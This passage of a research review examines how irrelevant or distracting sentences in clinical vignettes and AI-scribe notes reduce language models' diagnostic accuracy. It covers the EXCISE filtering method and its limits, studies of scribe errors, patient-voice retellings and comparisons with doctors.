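Measuring influence becomes worthwhile when a vignette contains more than one odd remark, as in the test with up to three unrelated ones. With one extra harmless remark, EXCISE scored 7 to 10 points higher than the version that uses only fit. Among the questions that the model had got wrong because of the added text, the fit-only version blocked the harmless remark in 59 to 67%, while EXCISE blocked the sentence that caused the error in 54 to 80%.

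Even so, the extra remarks made EXCISE less useful. Its average gain over no intervention fell from 17–23 points with no extra remark to 7–12 points with three. This is partly because the extra remarks had already weakened the distracting sentence's effect, so there was less accuracy to recover. The method's design may also contribute. Discordance is relative to the other sentences in the vignette, so a joke stands out less among other jokes, and EXCISE never blocks more than one sentence.

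Each vignette in this test had only one sentence written to match a wrong option. A transcript of a real consultation could contain dozens of irrelevant remarks, several of which might suggest wrong diagnoses.

### Where EXCISE fails

On MEDQA-TD, EXCISE restored the right answer in 71 to 81% of the questions where the distracting sentence had made Llama or Qwen3-8B switch to a wrong one. Blocking the known distracting sentence restored it in 90 to 94%, so most of EXCISE's failures came from choosing the wrong sentence or none.

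For bystander sentences, the condition about fit was the main problem. When EXCISE had correctly identified the sentence as the most influential, the sentence still missed the fit threshold in 14 to 19% of cases, perhaps because a remark about a relative's illness looks less out of place than a joke.

On MedDistractQA, the measure of influence was the weaker step, ranking the distracting sentence first in only 72 to 89% of the flipped questions, compared with 90 to 91% on MEDQA-TD. MedDistractQA's distracting sentences tend to harm the models' answers less, so their influence is harder to distinguish from that of ordinary findings.

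EXCISE also depends on how a model represents text. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct doesn't have the single dominant direction found in most of the other models, and its hidden states often don't mark the distracting sentence as the worst fit. EXCISE recovered only about 37% of the accuracy OLMo had lost. The signal was even weaker in MedGemma-27B, for which Hong and colleagues report no EXCISE results.

The method does not address false medical claims. A made-up treatment guideline may be relevant to the case, so a model has to check whether it is true instead of ignoring it.

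### Practical limits

EXCISE needs access to a model's answer scores, attention and hidden states, so outsiders can't apply it to most proprietary models, though the developers of those models could. Replacing the hidden states with vectors from a separate, publicly available model is a poor workaround because it lowered accuracy on MEDQA-TD by 4 to 15 points.

The method also needs a list of answer options, since it measures influence by the gap between two of them. Doctors don't usually supply such a list when they ask a model for a diagnosis. EXCISE also skips questions whose vignettes have fewer than three sentences.

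The main results depend on having many questions at once. EXCISE found the dominant direction in the hidden states by analysing all the vignettes in each test set together, without using the answers. Batches of 50 questions worked almost as well. For a single patient, the direction would have to come from earlier cases, and a version that did this kept 79 to 95% of the gain on MEDQA-TD.

For a vignette of n sentences, EXCISE runs the model 3n + 1 times: once for the original scores, n times to measure influence, and 2n times on shorter texts to measure fit. Eight sentences require 25 runs, which take 18 to 20 times as long as one run. The delay matters less if the model reasons in writing, because EXCISE then adds only about a second to an answer that takes two to six seconds. A patient record of 200 sentences would need 601 runs, many of them on much longer text.

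All the evidence comes from one preprint by EXCISE's developers, who also built the test on which the method gains the most. They chose its settings on separate questions, but the distracting sentences in those questions and in the test came from the same procedure. The largest model they report results for, Phi-4, has 14 billion parameters and scores about 25 points below the leading models on clean MedQA questions.

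## What exam results say about clinical use

Real consultations, unlike exam vignettes, contain far more talk than a doctor needs to record. In *Identifying relevant information in medical conversations to summarize a clinician-patient encounter*, Quiroz, Laranjo and colleagues (2020) asked two medically trained researchers to read transcripts of 44 general practice consultations in Sydney and highlight the words they would use to write a summary. They highlighted 9.1% of the words on average, and less than 20% in every consultation.

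They also highlighted only 26.6% of the medical terms. Many of the others were probably repeats, since a patient may say "headache" ten times and the summary needs it once, so the figure doesn't mean that three quarters of the medical terms were irrelevant to the patient. But a program that copied every medical term into the record would include many unnecessary ones.

### From the conversation to the record

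Software that drafts notes from a live consultation, known as an AI scribe, is supposed to leave the chatter out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. Language models searched the notes for errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each one. The 618 errors that survived were spread over 31.3% of the notes. Only 46 of them were irrelevant or misplaced text, so at most 46 notes (8%) had an error of this type. (Another 41 errors fitted none of the categories.)

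The method probably missed a lot of harmless irrelevant text, because the first model discarded errors that it classified as unimportant. The number of confirmed errors also depended heavily on how strict the review was. When Fox and colleagues reviewed a fifth of the notes again, they confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors with a strict instruction and 79.0% with a lenient one.

AI scribes also differ in how much irrelevant text they include. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, irrelevant text made up 4 of 66 errors in one product's draft notes and 15 of 61 in the other's. A reviewer complained that one draft "harped on" steroid injections that didn't matter.

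Fox and colleagues found an error that resembles a nonliteral distracting sentence. The patient's name was inaudible, and the scribe wrote "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug, in its place. A model that read the note later might take the word as a sign of cancer treatment, though nobody has tested this.

Doctors can edit an AI draft before they sign it. According to *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), they mainly compress and organise the text, and the final notes have a lower density of both everyday and clinical health terms. But they may have more to cut than before. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, the scribe's notes were longer than the doctor's own in most sections, but contained more substance only in the sections on signs and the treatment plan.

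These figures allow a rough estimate of the harm. If 8% of notes contained a remark as damaging as a MedDistractQA sentence, a model that loses 3.8 points on that test (the average for proprietary models with nonliteral sentences) would lose about 0.3 points over all notes, and one that loses 10.9 points would lose about 0.9. The real loss could be smaller, since most misplaced text doesn't suggest a wrong diagnosis, or larger, if notes contain many remarks that the strict review didn't count.

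### What later models do with the notes

Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that other software may copy a signed note, summarise it or use it as input, so a small error can spread through the patient's record. They argue that researchers should measure safety at those later stages as well as in the first draft.

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind. They altered the records of 300 hospital admissions from before doctors used language models for notes, then had models write the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay.

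Padding the record with copied notes or boilerplate had little effect on the quality of the summaries, even when the padding made up half of the record. Using AI-written summaries of the earlier notes as padding of the same length lowered rated accuracy by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale compared with the other padding. That difference is only about half as much as ratings vary between two runs on the same record.

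An added diagnosis was more likely to cause problems. Liu and colleagues had a model insert a tentative diagnosis that was not in the original record. The main model they tested repeated it in 24.6% of cases when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The models nearly always repeated the diagnosis as a possibility rather than a fact.

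A clinician on the team checked 24 of these cases and judged that the record did not support the added diagnosis in 14 of them. The model had repeated the diagnosis in seven of those 14, and the clinician thought this was likely to cause unnecessary tests or a change in care in five of the seven.

The tentative diagnosis is a misleading claim about the patient, so this result is closer to the tests with false medical claims than to MedDistractQA. The padding is more like irrelevant text, and the result with padding is fairly reassuring. But the padding wasn't meant to suggest a wrong diagnosis, and writing a summary is a different task from choosing a diagnosis.

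### Whether the test sentences are realistic

An obvious objection to the exam tests is that patients rarely make remarks like the ones in the questions, such as a joke about single-stranded DNA or a comment about an aunt's parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers. A language model based these remarks on the wrong answer options, which patients never see. In a clinic, a stray medical word would match a tempting wrong diagnosis only by coincidence.

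This is a good objection to the jokes, but a weaker one to the bystander sentences. People tend to mention illnesses that remind them of their own. A patient with headaches might bring up a neighbour's brain tumour, which is also a diagnosis a model might wrongly favour. Real remarks could therefore match the wrong diagnoses that a model might favour fairly often, while sounding much less odd than the ones in the tests, so they would be harder to filter out by how badly they fit the case.

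*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* examined how realistic robustness tests were in 33 studies published up to September 2025. Experts in the relevant medical field took part in 19 of the studies and helped design 18 of those. Two physicians judged whether each study tested something a practising clinician might plausibly ask a model. They rated 11 studies plausible, three mixed and 19 implausible. Only eight of the 19 studies involving these experts were rated plausible.

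The reviewers classed MedDistractQA as implausible because of "intentional misrepresentation", meaning an intent to deceive that would not arise in real clinical communication. This description fits a fake guideline better than a joke about a novel. The reviewers put the small-talk test by Safrai and colleagues in the same category, although patients often make small talk. The label seems to reflect the researchers' aim of misleading the model more than the content of the sentences. The reviewers call their classification preliminary.

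The reviewers' main conclusion, which doesn't depend on that label, is that current evidence is insufficient for decisions about using models in clinical decision support. They recommend running plausible tests alongside deliberate stress tests. The plausible tests should include incomplete data and ambiguous questions, and should check whether a model recognises questions outside its competence. They also want clinicians involved from the first design to the interpretation of results. They propose starting with narrow specialties, then testing conversations in which information arrives gradually, and finally running simulations with clinicians that put no patient at risk.

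### When somebody else's illness matters

Realistic tests would also have to deal with the fact that some remarks about other people are important. Suppose a 38-year-old man has had blood in his stool for a month, and his note contains one of these sentences:

- His father had bowel cancer at 42.
- His wife's father had bowel cancer at 42.

The first sentence indicates that the man's own risk is higher, and a doctor would consider it when deciding how soon to examine his bowel. The second is irrelevant to his inherited risk. But both name the same disease and describe someone other than the patient, so a model that matches keywords would treat them almost identically. A filter that removed every remark about other people would delete both.

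Whether a detail is irrelevant depends on the disease, the relationship and the question the doctor is trying to answer, so keeping only details about blood relatives doesn't solve the problem. If the man had a persistent cough, tuberculosis in a father-in-law who shares his home could matter more than tuberculosis in a father he hasn't seen for years.

The note may also name the wrong relative. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues tested, the patient's maternal grandmother had cancer, but a scribe recorded that the patient's mother had it. Cancer in a mother is usually stronger evidence of a patient's risk than cancer in a grandmother. A filter could correctly keep the scribe's sentence as relevant and still pass on a false family history.

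Experts don't fully agree on what is relevant either. In the study by Quiroz and colleagues, a second researcher marked five of the same transcripts, and the two researchers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.52). Part of the disagreement came from highlighting different mentions of the same word, so they may have agreed more closely about the content.

The exam tests can't reveal this problem with filters because their bystander sentences are all meant to be useless. A filter that always deleted the added sentence would get an excellent score. A fairer test would also include sentences that change the correct answer, like the one about the man's father. A model would then lose marks for ignoring a relative's relevant illness as well as for being misled by an irrelevant one.

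### Cases in patients' own words

Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, came a little closer to clinical practice by changing the narrator. They had a language model retell 1,000 MedQA cases in three ways. The first version kept the clinical style. In the second, patients described their illness along with their worries about money and work. In the third, they talked about family and tradition and used bodily metaphors. A separate automatic check confirmed that each version kept the original facts, and three physicians found no missing or altered facts in a sample of 300 retellings.

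All 12 open models tested did worse with the patients' versions. Average accuracy was 63.5% with the clinical version, 54.6% with the money and work version, and 53.1% with the family and tradition version. Larger models were more accurate, but their losses were not noticeably smaller.

In one case, a 53-year-old shopkeeper has become rude and forgetful and struggles to find words. The correct diagnosis is Pick's disease, a dementia that affects behaviour and language. In the clinical version he "denies" hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models answered correctly. In the version with metaphors he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and 8 of the 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes visual hallucinations.

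Singh and colleagues conclude that the models mistook the metaphor for a symptom. That may have happened, but the money and work version suggests this isn't the full explanation. In that version, the shopkeeper says plainly that he isn't seeing things, and the original exam vignette is attached at the end. The models' answers were still distributed in exactly the same way, with eight for Lewy body dementia.

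The retellings change much more than style, so the loss can't be attributed to irrelevant content alone. They average 261 and 301 words, compared with 117 for the clinical version. Most also add details that could matter medically, such as a home remedy. The language model that wrote them also ran at a more random setting for the patients' versions. Singh and colleagues found that the loss did not grow with length or with the amount of added medical detail, but acknowledge they can't isolate the effect of the patient's voice.

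The best clue to the effect of irrelevant content comes from 84 questions whose money and work version, like the shopkeeper's, included the complete original vignette as well as the patient's account. The models scored 6.8 points lower on this version than on the clinical one. This is only suggestive, because the questions were not chosen at random and the patient's account included some relevant details. However, unlike a MedDistractQA sentence, the account was not written to favour a wrong option.

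### Extracting the facts first

Singh and colleagues also tested whether models do better if they first reduce the patient's account to the medical facts. In one method, the model filled in a fixed form with fields such as symptoms, medications and test results. In another, it rewrote the account as an ordinary clinical vignette. The model then answered without seeing the patient's own words. The table gives average accuracy for the 11 models that could follow the procedure. The gap was calculated from unrounded scores.

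| Method | Clinical version (%) | Patients' versions (%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.5 | 54.7 | 9.8 |
| Chain of thought | 67.6 | 58.6 | 9.0 |
| Chain of thought and instruction to ignore the patient's style | 66.3 | 58.7 | 7.7 |
| Filling in a form | 56.4 | 51.5 | 4.9 |
| Rewriting as a vignette | 63.3 | 58.6 | 4.7 |

Filling in the form halved the gap, but mainly by making the models worse on the clinical version. The forms kept 72 to 80% of the facts, depending on the version, while the rewrites kept 81 to 96%. The form's instructions also excluded home remedies. That can remove real evidence, since some herbal products damage the liver or interfere with prescribed drugs.

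Rewriting halved the gap and raised accuracy on the patients' versions by 3.9 points. Qwen3-8B with thinking off gained 7.4 points on them, but only 2.8 on MEDQA-TD when Hong and colleagues had it rewrite the questions. The instructions may explain part of the difference. Singh and colleagues listed what to keep and what to drop, such as money worries and metaphors, while Hong and colleagues asked only for the useful parts. The texts were also very different, so confirming this would require a direct comparison of the two prompts.

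The rewrites also contained invented details. About a third of the rewrites made from the patients' versions gave a numerical age that the patient had not stated, and half of these ages were wrong by eight years or more. Between 19% and 29% included a measurement or dose that was not in the account. Singh and colleagues therefore advise keeping the patient's own words visible to the doctor.

### Typing errors and missing words

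In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) introduced typing errors into text, replaced words with others that sound alike, or removed words, but added nothing irrelevant. Three models then classified the emotion in tweets or the disease area of medical abstracts, and two of them also answered questions about medical notes.

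In 151 of 270 results, performance improved or fell by less than 5% of its original level. In 15, it fell by more than half. The 270 results seem to include several scores for each test condition, so they are not separate experiments. Removing words reduced performance the most, which is unsurprising because it can remove information needed to answer the question.

One of the improvements shows how a single medical word can dominate an answer. A model classified an abstract about gallbladder cancer as "neoplasm" (an abnormal growth such as a tumour), but the official label was "digestive system disease". When Joshi and colleagues garbled words such as "cancer", the model switched to the official label. Gallbladder cancer is both a neoplasm and a disease of the digestive system, so the first answer was also reasonable.

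These results are useful for judging how models handle careless typing, but they are little help in predicting how a correctly spelled remark about a neighbour's tumour would affect their answers.

### How doctors compare

The concern about distracting sentences rests partly on the belief that doctors ignore them, a belief that Vishwanath and colleagues did not test. The two reviewers who checked a sample of MEDQA-TD judged nearly all the added sentences useless as evidence, but they had been asked to look for useless sentences, which is easier than ignoring them while working on a diagnosis.

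There is some evidence that irrelevant material affects people too. Trainees in the MedPAIR study answered more accurately when the cases left out the less relevant sentences, though shortening the cases may have made the answers easier to guess. Misleading sentences had little effect on Jia and Liang's readers, but answering questions about a Wikipedia paragraph is much simpler than answering questions about a clinical case.

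In *Why Do Doctors Make Mistakes?* (2014), Mamede and colleagues gave doctors written cases with salient distracting findings, which are striking features of the patient that suggest the wrong disease. These findings could lead doctors to a wrong diagnosis, which suggests that doctors don't reliably filter out irrelevant details. But a doctor has good reason to consider a patient's findings before setting them aside, so being misled by one is more understandable than diagnosing an illness because it was mentioned in a joke.

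To compare doctors with the models directly, researchers would give doctors the same questions, with each doctor seeing only one version of any question. If doctors answered 80% of the clean questions correctly, the study would need roughly 1,900 answers to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 3.8 points. For a loss of 20 points, about 80 answers to each version would be enough. Both numbers would be somewhat higher in practice because answers from the same doctor tend to be similar.

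Testing doctors who can see the model's answer would be even more informative about clinical use. A doctor who read GPT-4o's reply about the boy with red urine would probably notice that it treated a joke as evidence and reject the diagnosis. The error would be much harder to catch if the joke had influenced the diagnosis but the reply didn't mention it.
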